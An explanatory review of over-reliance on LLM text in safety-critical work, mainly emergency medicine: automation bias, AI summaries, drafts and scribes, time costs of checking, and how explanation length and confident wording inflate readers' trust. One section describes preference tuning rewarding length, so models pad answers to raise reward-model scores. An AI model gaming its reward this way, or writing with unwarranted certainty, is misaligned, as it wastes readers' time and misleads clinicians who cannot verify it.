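# Over-reliance on AI-generated text in safety-critical work, and the design choices that limit it

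## How AI-generated text enters safety-critical work

A *safety-critical workflow* is a series of tasks in which a wrong or late decision can injure or kill someone. Examples include treating patients, flying aircraft, dispatching ambulances and running chemical plants. People in these fields increasingly act on text from *large language models* (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write answers, summaries and drafts. The text often saves effort, but it can be wrong, and it can take longer to read and check than the situation allows. *Over-reliance* means accepting AI output that a person should have rejected, corrected or checked.

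An emergency physician about to see a new patient turns to the written record, because the patient may be too ill or confused to give a history. The physician has a few minutes at most to look through it. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the words in the notes available to emergency physicians in one US health system. The median chart in 2022 held 58,662 words, and nearly one in five was longer than *Moby Dick*.

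An LLM can reduce a patient's chart to a sentence. Emergency physicians already open their notes with such a sentence, called a "one-liner", which says who the patient is, what history is relevant and why they came in. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write one-liners for 99 past visits. The model picked the relevant notes from a set of up to seven, then wrote its sentence following three examples by physicians. Twenty-one emergency physicians compared the results with the treating physicians' one-liners, without knowing which was which. They preferred the LLM's version in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, and called the rest ties. They also rated the LLM's sentences as more accurate, at 4.18 against 3.40 on a five-point scale.

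That margin probably makes the LLM look better than it was. The reviewers judged both sentences against the notes the LLM had worked from, so anything the treating physician had learned at the bedside could look like an invention. In early versions, the LLM presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and old test results as if they came from the current visit. Adding the examples made both mistakes rarer but did not eliminate them. A well-written sentence that puts an old normal result under today's date could falsely reassure a physician.

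The reviewers had the notes beside them and worked in one uninterrupted session. Emergency physicians on shift face 12 or 13 interruptions an hour and, as Golchini and colleagues point out, lack the time to check a summary against the full chart. The experiment therefore measured the quality of the sentences but not what a hurried reader would do with a bad one.

### Advice, summaries and drafts

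The one-liner is a summary. LLMs also produce advice and drafts, and the reader's job is different in each case.

*Advice* concerns what to do, such as which diagnosis to consider, which drug to give or which valve to close. The reader has to judge whether the advice fits the case. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that how hard this is depends on the form of the advice. When software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot, but checking a diagnosis that an LLM proposes in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as working one out from scratch. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis to explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended cases.

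The wording of a request can also affect how much caution a model expresses in its advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent LLMs business statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models expressed proper caution in 92–100% of answers to academic questions, but in 7–18% of answers to requests for practical advice. Nobody has shown that the same drop occurs in medical or technical emergencies, but requests in an emergency are nearly always practical.

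A *summary* covers the facts so far and leaves the decision to the reader, who must check whether it is faithful to its source. It may contain a statement that the source does not support (an *unsupported addition*, often called a hallucination), or omit a relevant fact that the source contains (a *left-out fact*). A suspicious reader can look up an addition, but nothing on the screen points to a left-out fact. Some errors are subtler than either. One reviewer in the one-liner study noticed that both the LLM's and the physician's sentences about a patient mentioned a clot in a vein of the brain. Doctors had suspected the clot at first, but the final MRI scan did not appear to show it.

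A *draft* is text for a person to check, edit and then sign or send, such as a discharge note or a reply to a patient. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a system that drafts discharge notes from the patient's initial emergency record and prescription list. An *AI scribe* records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from the speech. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the result as a change in clinicians' role from decision-maker to AI reviewer. Once a clinician signs a draft, its mistakes become part of the record, and the next physician or LLM to read it will treat them as fact.

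### Over-reliance and automation bias

Because over-reliance is something people do rather than feel, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates it from trust. Trust makes people more willing to rely on a system, but so does the wish to save time. A physician who distrusts the software but signs a faulty draft unread at the end of a shift has over-relied on it. So has a physician who reads about the clot in the summary above and treats the patient as though the scan had confirmed it.

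*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own check. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a clear case that did not involve an LLM. A doctor had ordered Dilantin, which prevents seizures. The nurse fetching the drug noticed that the patient's medication record did not match the dispensing cabinet's screen, but accepted the screen as correct. The patient received diltiazem, which slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. Staff caught the error the next morning, when the patient's pulse and blood pressure had dropped significantly.

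Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types. One is the *error of commission*, in which a person follows wrong machine advice. Many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which trace the heart's electrical activity, print a suggested diagnosis in words. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of printouts with a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

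An *error of omission* is a failure to act because the machine did not flag the problem. Sánchez cites an experiment with ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, so we can infer little about ordinary screening from the size of the drop.

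An error of omission is a person's mistake, and is easy to confuse with a fact left out of the text. If a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor who sees no allergy mentioned, does not ask about one and prescribes penicillin has made an error of omission. A doctor who asks anyway has not made this error, even though the summary has the same flaw.

### From cockpits to clinics

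Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) credits Skitka and colleagues with introducing the term in 1999, in a study of students who performed simulated flight tasks. On some tasks, students with an unreliable computer aid made more errors than students without one. Those with the aid often followed it even when they knew it was not fully reliable and when other information contradicted it.

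*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and explained it in terms of attention. People monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias depends on similar processes. They found this bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it.

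Attention turned to medicine soon afterwards. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers from many fields and kept 74, of which about 30 concerned healthcare, slightly more than concerned aviation. Workload, task complexity and time pressure all affected how much people over-relied on automation. The two reviews differ on training, which Goddard and colleagues list among the measures that can reduce automation bias. Both can be right if training lowers the error rate without bringing it near zero. Later evidence does not settle the question. In one recent trial, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse when given faulty LLM advice, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

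In her thesis, Goddard also pooled four medical studies of written computer output, three on ECG readings and one on medication orders. When the output was wrong, people who saw it made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people who worked without it. After weighting the studies, she put the increase in risk at 26%. The texts were short printed readings and orders that predate LLMs, so the figure shows that wrong text can mislead professionals but should not be used as an estimate for current systems.

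### Rejecting good advice

People also go wrong by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*. Goddard calls individual cases of disuse "errors of dismissal", and her experiment shows how serious they can be.

Twenty-six British general practitioners each worked through 20 simulated prescribing cases. They chose a prescription, saw computer advice and could then change their minds. The advice was right 70% of the time. The doctors were right in 50.4% of cases before the advice and 58.3% after it. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%. Switching from right to wrong is the clearest sign of automation bias.

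The doctors also made errors when the advice was correct. Their final answer was wrong in 41.7% of cases, but the advice was wrong in only 30%, so in at least 11.7% of cases they chose a wrong prescription despite correct advice. That is more than twice the share in which they abandoned a right answer because of bad advice. A doctor who had accepted every suggestion would have been right in 70% of cases.

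Prescribers should not blindly follow a tool that is wrong three times in ten, but a campaign that only taught these doctors to distrust it could have made their prescribing worse. The sensible aim is reliance that matches how often the system is right, which researchers call *calibrated* reliance. A system's average accuracy is a poor guide to this, because the system may be dependable on one kind of statement and weak on another, as GPT-4o was on the timing of events in the one-liner study. Sánchez describes an ideal calibrated clinician, who forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement, but does not claim that clinicians behave this way. Clinicians may be legally liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for disregarding a right one.

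### Late decisions and wrong decisions

AI text can do harm by delaying a decision or by introducing an error into it. Both risks depend on how much time and effort a person needs to check whether an AI statement is right.

If a summary makes ten claims about a patient and each takes half a minute to trace in the chart, checking them all takes five minutes. *Time Motion Analysis of Emergency Physician Workload in Urgent Care Settings* (Odorizzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians at a Canadian hospital spent an average of 3.2 minutes reviewing a patient's information on the computer. Those patients mostly had less urgent problems. Checking every claim would make a physician late, but checking none would pass on any errors in the summary, so most physicians will check some claims and hope the rest are correct.

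The limited evidence on time is consistent with this. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a test in which eight physicians answered 19 questions about patients' heart failure history. They took 10.30 minutes on average with the record alone and 9.45 when they also had an LLM summary to check against it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Performance evaluation of large language models* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which LLM assistance cut emergency physicians' median time to a diagnosis from 32 minutes to about 16. The tasks were too different to compare the results directly. A saving as large as the second could come from faster reasoning, less checking or both, and timing alone can't distinguish between them.

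AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce clinicians' workload, and that clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, ambiguity and lack of time may increase both the need for support and the risk of over-reliance.

How much checking is worth the delay depends on the decision. A two-minute check matters little when verifying a discharge letter but could be fatal during a cardiac arrest. Design can make checking faster. Golchini and colleagues, for instance, propose attaching the supporting excerpt to each claim in a summary, so that a physician could verify the important claims without searching the chart.

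### Why most of the evidence is medical

Researchers can measure over-reliance only where someone can establish the right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues say this is why earlier research concentrated on fields such as medicine and programming, which have clear standards for judging an output. Medicine also has plenty of material to study, because researchers can compare an AI summary with the chart it summarizes, and hospitals already employ people to read long records and sign notes.

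Aviation has a longer history of research on automation, but much of that work concerned alerts and other signals that interrupt the user rather than prose. The attention-based explanation probably also applies to a dispatcher or control-room operator who reads AI text while handling other tasks, since it came from work outside hospitals. The numbers do not apply, because a dispatcher may have seconds where a physician has minutes, and may have no written record to check the text against. Even within medicine, Sánchez found that the evidence of harm from relying on AI came from single studies or studies with weak designs, several of them simulations in which no patient was at risk.

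## Why AI text runs long and what it costs to read

LLMs often write more than a person would for the same purpose, and every extra sentence takes time to read and perhaps to check. One likely cause of the extra length is how developers train the models.

### How training can favour length

After an LLM has learned to write from a large collection of text, developers tune it on human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they like better. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that scores answers to predict which ones raters would prefer. They then tune the LLM to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

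The usual formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical tool for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

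A preference for longer answers can enter through the scores, even though the formula has no term for length. Suppose raters respond mostly to quality, q, but also slightly to the number of words, L. The score that best fits their choices is then r = q + bL, where b is the amount each extra word adds to the score. If b is 0.005, a 300-word answer scores one point higher than an equally good 100-word answer, and raters choose it 73% of the time. Even if the longer answer were almost a full point worse in quality, raters would still choose it more than half the time.

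Even a weak preference for longer answers matters, because tuning reinforces anything that reliably raises the score. If raters picked the longer of two equally good answers only 55% of the time, few people reviewing their choices would notice. The reward model would still score the longer answer slightly higher every time, and an LLM can add words more easily than insight. Its answers would grow until the loss in quality or the penalty for drift outweighed the gain in score from added length.

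Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, cite earlier work for the claim that current reward models systematically give higher scores to longer, more comprehensive answers, but did not test this themselves. In their own experiment, they asked ten LLMs from 2025 a total of 1,024 questions based on physics, biology and history textbooks. Each question called for one kind of explanation, such as the economic causes of the fall of Rome. On the simplest questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 covered 92.5% of the explanations called for, but these made up only 44% of the explanations it gave. The rest were true and related to the topic but not requested.

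Kim and Kim then gave the models documents containing the facts needed for the requested explanation. GPT-5's average answer shrank from 487 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 237, but on the simplest questions the share of its explanations that had been requested rose only to 49%. The shorter answers were denser but contained nearly the same proportion of unrequested material. A hospital that limits its software to 100 words could therefore get a dense paragraph that still includes material nobody requested, although Kim and Kim did not test medical text.

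Developers can correct for length in the reward model. They can estimate how much length alone raises the score, using pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality, then subtract the effect of each answer's length from its score before tuning the LLM. They can also show raters pairs of similar length, or add pairs in which the shorter answer is better. But the extra words in a longer answer are sometimes useful, so too strong a correction removes useful content along with the padding.

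Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* when they tried to bring AI-drafted replies to patients closer to what clinicians write. They compared drafts from three small LLMs with replies by expert clinicians who had time to write well. Before any extra training, 7% of the drafts' content matched something in the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered 26% of what the clinician had written. After training on 144,000 past exchanges, the figures were 15% and 16%, so clinicians would have had less to delete but more to add. Training on pairs of better and worse replies gave results in between, at 13% and 18%.

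### Notes were already growing

Clinicians' notes were getting longer before clinicians used LLMs to write them. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.7 million notes from outpatient visits at Oregon Health & Science University. The median note grew 60%, from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. In 2018, 59% of the words in a typical note repeated, in the same order, text from the same author's previous note about the patient.

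Software makes it easy to fill a clinical note without typing. Clinicians typed 29% of the text in the average 2018 note. They copied 15% from elsewhere in the record, and templates supplied the other 56%, such as imported medication lists. Copying a paragraph takes a second or two, but everyone who opens the note later has to read that paragraph or decide to skip it.

Intensive care notes are longer still. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analysed 60,127 daily notes from one medical intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. Notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) had a median of 10,690 characters, or about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. Over the period, the copied share of their text rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.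 Their notes were longest on days when they had the most notes to write. Senior doctors on the unit wrote a median of 1,922 characters per note, probably in part because they could add to the resident's note without repeating it.

Both studies come from the same institution, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Rule and colleagues mention an estimate by Epic, a large supplier of record software, that its customers' notes doubled in length over the same decade, but Epic did not explain how it got that number. AI text has to be compared with this baseline. An AI note of 600 words would be long for a message to a patient but ordinary for an outpatient visit.

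### How long AI drafts and scribe notes are

AI-drafted replies to patients are generally longer than those clinicians write themselves, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which found 35 studies of such drafts. The gap varies. In one study described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5's answers to 50 angry or unhappy messages were about three times as long as the clinicians'. AI replies can also be harder to read. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), they used more complex language than clinicians' replies, although physicians rated them as more empathetic.

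At a Dutch hospital, clinicians saw a GPT-4 draft beside each patient's message and could start their reply from the draft or from a blank page. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports on 919 replies. When clinicians started from a blank page, the median unused draft was 49 words long and the median reply was 34. When they kept a substantial part of the draft, the median draft was 53 words long and the median reply was 54. Clinicians who kept a draft's wording generally kept its length too, but they chose when to use a draft, so the two groups of messages may have differed.

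The extra text in a draft is often advice. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that their small LLMs, before extra training, included a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% of clinicians' replies. The models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example from the same research. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, but the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. With a draft like this, the physician spends time reading and removing the advice and still has to write the question that matters.

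AI scribes give a less consistent picture. Wolfe and Welsh (2026), in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, reviewed several studies that appear to disagree:

| Study | Setting and comparison | Finding on text |
|---|---|---|
| Duggan et al., 2025 | 46 outpatient clinicians, before and after getting an AI scribe | Notes 20.6% longer |
| Preiksaitis et al., 2026 | One emergency department, with and without an AI scribe | Shorter notes with the scribe |
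| Morey et al., 2025 | One emergency department, AI scribe against human scribes | Physicians contributed more characters with the AI scribe |

In the study by Morey and colleagues, physicians who contributed more text with an AI scribe did not necessarily produce longer notes, because a human scribe types and corrects much of the note for the physician. In the study by Preiksaitis and colleagues, clinicians used the scribe in only 11% of eligible visits, mostly less serious ones, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of its use. Less serious cases may need shorter notes whoever writes them. These studies used different products, settings and comparisons, so they cannot establish whether AI scribes lengthen notes in general.

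*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied the introduction of an AI scribe in 14 US emergency departments. Text copied forward from earlier records appeared in 9.4% of notes written with the scribe and 18.3% of other notes. Clinicians also typed 722 fewer characters per note, but the finished notes may not have been shorter, because the scribe could have added its own text.

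Clinicians' accounts suggest that AI-drafted notes are sometimes too long. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 30 clinicians at one California health system explained how they edited drafts from AI scribes. One called the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy", and several said they trimmed repeated plans and minor details. Another pointed out that clinicians pressed for time write in short bullet points. The researchers selected mostly frequent users, so these complaints came largely from people who continued to use the software.

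### What a longer text costs to read

A rough formula for the time needed to use a text safely is:

Total time = (words ÷ reading speed) + (claims checked × time per check)

Suppose a physician reads 240 words a minute, a plausible speed for an adult reading non-fiction silently. Suppose the text makes one checkable claim every 20 words and each check takes half a minute. The intensive care note's 10,690 characters come to about 1,780 words, at six characters per word including the space.

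| Text | Reading | Checking every claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-word answer | 15 seconds | 3 claims, 1.5 minutes | 1.75 minutes |
| 600-word answer | 2.5 minutes | 30 claims, 15 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Intensive care note | 7.4 minutes | 89 claims, 44.5 minutes | about 52 minutes |

Patterson and colleagues point out that emergency physicians often see three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about 20 minutes for each. That time has to cover the interview, examination, tests, treatment, calls to other specialists, discharge instructions and the record. Reading and fully checking the 60-word answer would take 9% of the visit, the 600-word answer 88%, and the intensive care note more than two and a half times the whole visit. At the same reading speed, reading the median emergency patient's chart of 58,662 words without checking it would take just over four hours.

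No physician would check every claim, because many are familiar or don't affect the decision. Odorizzi and colleagues recorded 3.2 minutes for computer review. A physician who spent all of that time on a 600-word answer would have about 40 seconds left after reading it, enough to check one claim in thirty.

Checking takes up most of the time in this calculation. Every 20 words take five seconds to read and 30 seconds to verify. If an editor cut the 600-word answer to 300 words but kept all 30 claims, the total would fall by only 75 seconds. If the editor also removed half the claims, it would fall by almost nine minutes. Keeping the full text but reducing each check to ten seconds would save ten minutes. A word limit therefore saves little time for a reader who must verify everything, unless it also removes claims the reader does not need. The total time depends on word count alone if the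 reader checks nothing.

The estimate depends on the assumed reading and checking times. Dense medical text may take longer to read than ordinary non-fiction, while an experienced physician can skim a familiar format much faster. Checking an allergy may take five seconds if the record has a reliable list, but several minutes if the evidence is in an old letter. A hospital could substitute its own timings before deciding how long a summary should be.

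### Where drafts have saved or lost time

The effect of AI drafts on physicians' time is best documented for replies to patients. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians in San Diego to receive AI drafts immediately or three weeks later. Another 70 physicians received no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but that difference could be due to chance.

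In the group that received drafts immediately, median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31. One draft reproduced in the study has 103 words and would take about 26 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so five extra seconds would not be enough for a text of that length. The physicians may have skimmed or ignored many drafts, or read them after clicking to start the reply, when the software counted the time as writing.

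In the Dutch hospital, drafts reduced writing time but added reading time. Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds before starting their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. They then took 74 seconds to write, compared with 88. Total times were almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. Clinicians who started from the draft but discarded nearly all of its text took 171 seconds, although total time did not differ significantly across the groups. Among replies that kept much of the draft, the median total was 117 seconds for short messages and 198 for long ones. Longer messages may also have dealt with harder questions, so word count may not explain the whole difference.

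A larger New York University study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), found a small gain among 75 healthcare workers over about ten months. Using drafts reduced response time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds per message according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the software wrote a draft for every incoming message, and any time spent reading drafts for the 80% that never received a reply was wasted. The researchers estimated that reviewing a draft added 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. They could not tell how often people read the drafts they did not use.

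AI drafts can make some clinicians' work feel easier without saving time. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians used an average of 20% of the available drafts. Hu and colleagues report that the pilot did not change the time spent reading or writing, but that participants' scores for workload and exhaustion fell. Starting from an imperfect draft may take less effort than writing from scratch, even if it takes as long.

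Dartmouth reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would spend writing their own, and describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations. That is the whole collection, of which the researchers used about 144,000 conversations for training. They tested the models on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. No clinician edited the drafts during the tests. A separate AI model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and counted the content that someone would have to add or delete to make the two match.

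By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by 25–26%. Another clinician's reply would reduce it by only 24%, because clinicians answer the same message in different ways. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a description of what good replies contain, covered 43% of the clinician's content, compared with 25% for a second clinician. However, 80% of Gemini's content matched nothing in the clinician's reply, compared with 74% for the second clinician.

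Seegmiller and colleagues gave additions and deletions equal weight, but deletions probably take less time. A physician can delete an unwanted paragraph in a second after reading it, whereas adding a missing question requires thought. The measure could therefore overstate the effort of editing a draft that is merely too long. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content. The team plans to measure actual editing time.

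Whether an AI scribe saves time depends on the product and on what it replaces. Wolfe and Welsh describe a randomized trial of 238 outpatient physicians in which one scribe reduced time spent on notes by 9.5%, while another made no significant difference. In Duggan and colleagues' study, clinicians spent 20.4% less time on notes that were 20.6% longer. This left more text for later readers, and the study did not measure the time they spent on it. Emergency physicians in Morey and colleagues' pilot spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human one.

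Kashiouris and colleagues compared notes that the same clinicians wrote with and without an AI scribe. Median editing time was 19.2 minutes with the scribe and 18.4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But notes were ready about 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6 hours earlier for discharged ones, apparently because clinicians began work on finishing them sooner. Having the note hours earlier could matter far more to the next team treating the patient than a minute of editing.

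AI advice can make decisions take longer. Goh and colleagues reported in 2025 that physicians who used GPT-4 to work through patient management cases took longer than physicians without it. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI saved time in emergency diagnosis, but neither result isolates the effect of the length of the AI's answers. A physician may take longer because the answer is wordy, because it raises a possibility worth considering, or because it is wrong and needs checking.

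Researchers have measured extra seconds when clinicians read drafted messages, extra minutes when physicians replaced human scribes with AI ones, and more time spent on written cases. None of these studies recorded a patient receiving treatment later because an AI text was too long. The risk that long AI text will delay action in an emergency department, cockpit, dispatch centre or control room is an inference from reading speed and the time available. That inference is reasonable where people have only seconds to act, but these studies do not show that such delays happen.

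### Whether longer notes contain more errors

In the intensive care study, the total number of errors in a note was not associated with its length. Grattan and colleagues randomly chose 180 notes written by residents, kept 173 for analysis and compared the copied text with medication records, scans, orders and specialists' recommendations. They found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

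Most of the errors (61%) were gaps, such as a plan that did not mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 28% were statements that contradicted the record. One note included a statement, copied from two days earlier, that there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two X-rays or similar scans in the past 24 hours. The remaining 11% were statements that were no longer true. Neither gaps nor contradictions were more common in longer notes.

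Longer notes also had a larger share of copied text, so the reviewer had more material to check in them but still did not find more errors. The sample was large enough to reveal fairly weak relationships. Out-of-date statements were more common in notes with a higher proportion of copied text, with a correlation of 0.22 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This suggests that copying contributes more than length to outdated information.

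The study had one reviewer, who checked only copied text, so errors in typed or templated passages did not count. It did not examine whether the errors affected patients. People assembled the notes, and an LLM produces errors differently. If each claim in an AI answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with three claims would have a 3% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims would have a 26% chance. Real errors may cluster in difficult cases, and cutting claims can remove facts the reader needs, so this example does not show that a shorter answer is safer.

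Even if length does not add errors to a note, it could make existing errors harder to find or easier to believe, depending on the reader. Less copying does not guarantee a more accurate record either. The AI scribe notes in the 14 emergency departments were about half as likely to contain copied text, which should reduce one source of outdated statements, but Kashiouris and colleagues did not check whether the new text was correct.

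## How the length of an answer affects trust and error detection

People who lack the time to check an AI answer have to judge it partly by how it reads. A long explanation may seem better informed than a short one even when it isn't, but the extra detail may also reveal a mistake. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly by showing members of the public AI answers to quiz questions and puzzles. None of their experiments took place in a safety-critical workflow.

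### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

When an LLM answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. The probability of the option it chooses is the *model confidence*. Readers usually see an explanation but not this number, and the explanation may sound just as certain at 46% confidence as at 96%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in AI answers with the model's own confidence. The difference between the two is the *calibration gap*. In their invented example, an LLM picks option C with 46% confidence, and a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that C is right at 95%, a gap of 49 percentage points. The right answer is A.

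A single answer can't show whether a level of confidence is justified, because the answer is simply right or wrong. Over many answers, a confidence of 90% is justified if about 90% of them are right. The researchers therefore sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

Calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 60 answers and 60% confident in each of another 40, and half the answers in each group are right. The reader's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28, where 0 would be perfect calibration.

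The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the reader's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score for each, known as the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, is a separate skill from calibration. If half of an AI system's answers are right, a reader who is 50% confident in every one is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which to check. Discrimination is more useful to a physician who has time to verify only two claims in a summary.

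In their first experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 US adults 40 questions each, with an LLM's ordinary explanation of each answer. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the full range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time.

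The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with scores of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers' confidence scored 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Readers were also far too confident in the multiple-choice answers, but their calibration error for the trivia answers was close to the model's. Readers can therefore be much worse than a model at telling right answers from wrong ones even when their calibration error is about the same.

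### What longer explanations did to readers' confidence

The second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. They also asked for a long explanation, a short one or only the statement of certainty, which made nine versions. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the median short one had 24 to 34, and the statement alone had nine words.

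Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the statement, with no explanation. The Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are if a difference exists and if it does not, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. Both values are strong evidence that length affects confidence, but Bayes factors do not measure how much confidence increased.

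Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. Scores were low at every length partly because the researchers assigned the confidence wording regardless of the model's confidence, so readers often saw "I am sure" above an answer that the model had rated as doubtful.

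Different people saw the same question with answers of different lengths, so hard questions could not have ended up mainly in one group. But the longer answers also contained more argument. In one example, about two carts that collide and stick together, the long "not completely sure" version contained a doubt followed by reasoning that led back to the original answer, while the short version contained only a doubt. Readers may have responded to the added reasoning as well as to the length.

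These readers also had little means of checking the model's answers. In the multiple-choice tests, they answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of those cases and the model in 39%. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic judged the model's answers no better than others did. Length may have less effect on a physician reading about a familiar patient, who knows more than these participants did, but the experiment did not test this.

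### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The wording also strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for each step. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to a confidence of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" to anything above that up to 75%, and "sure" to anything above 75%. They based the estimate on existing ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those in which the reader had happened to see the matching wording.

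| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

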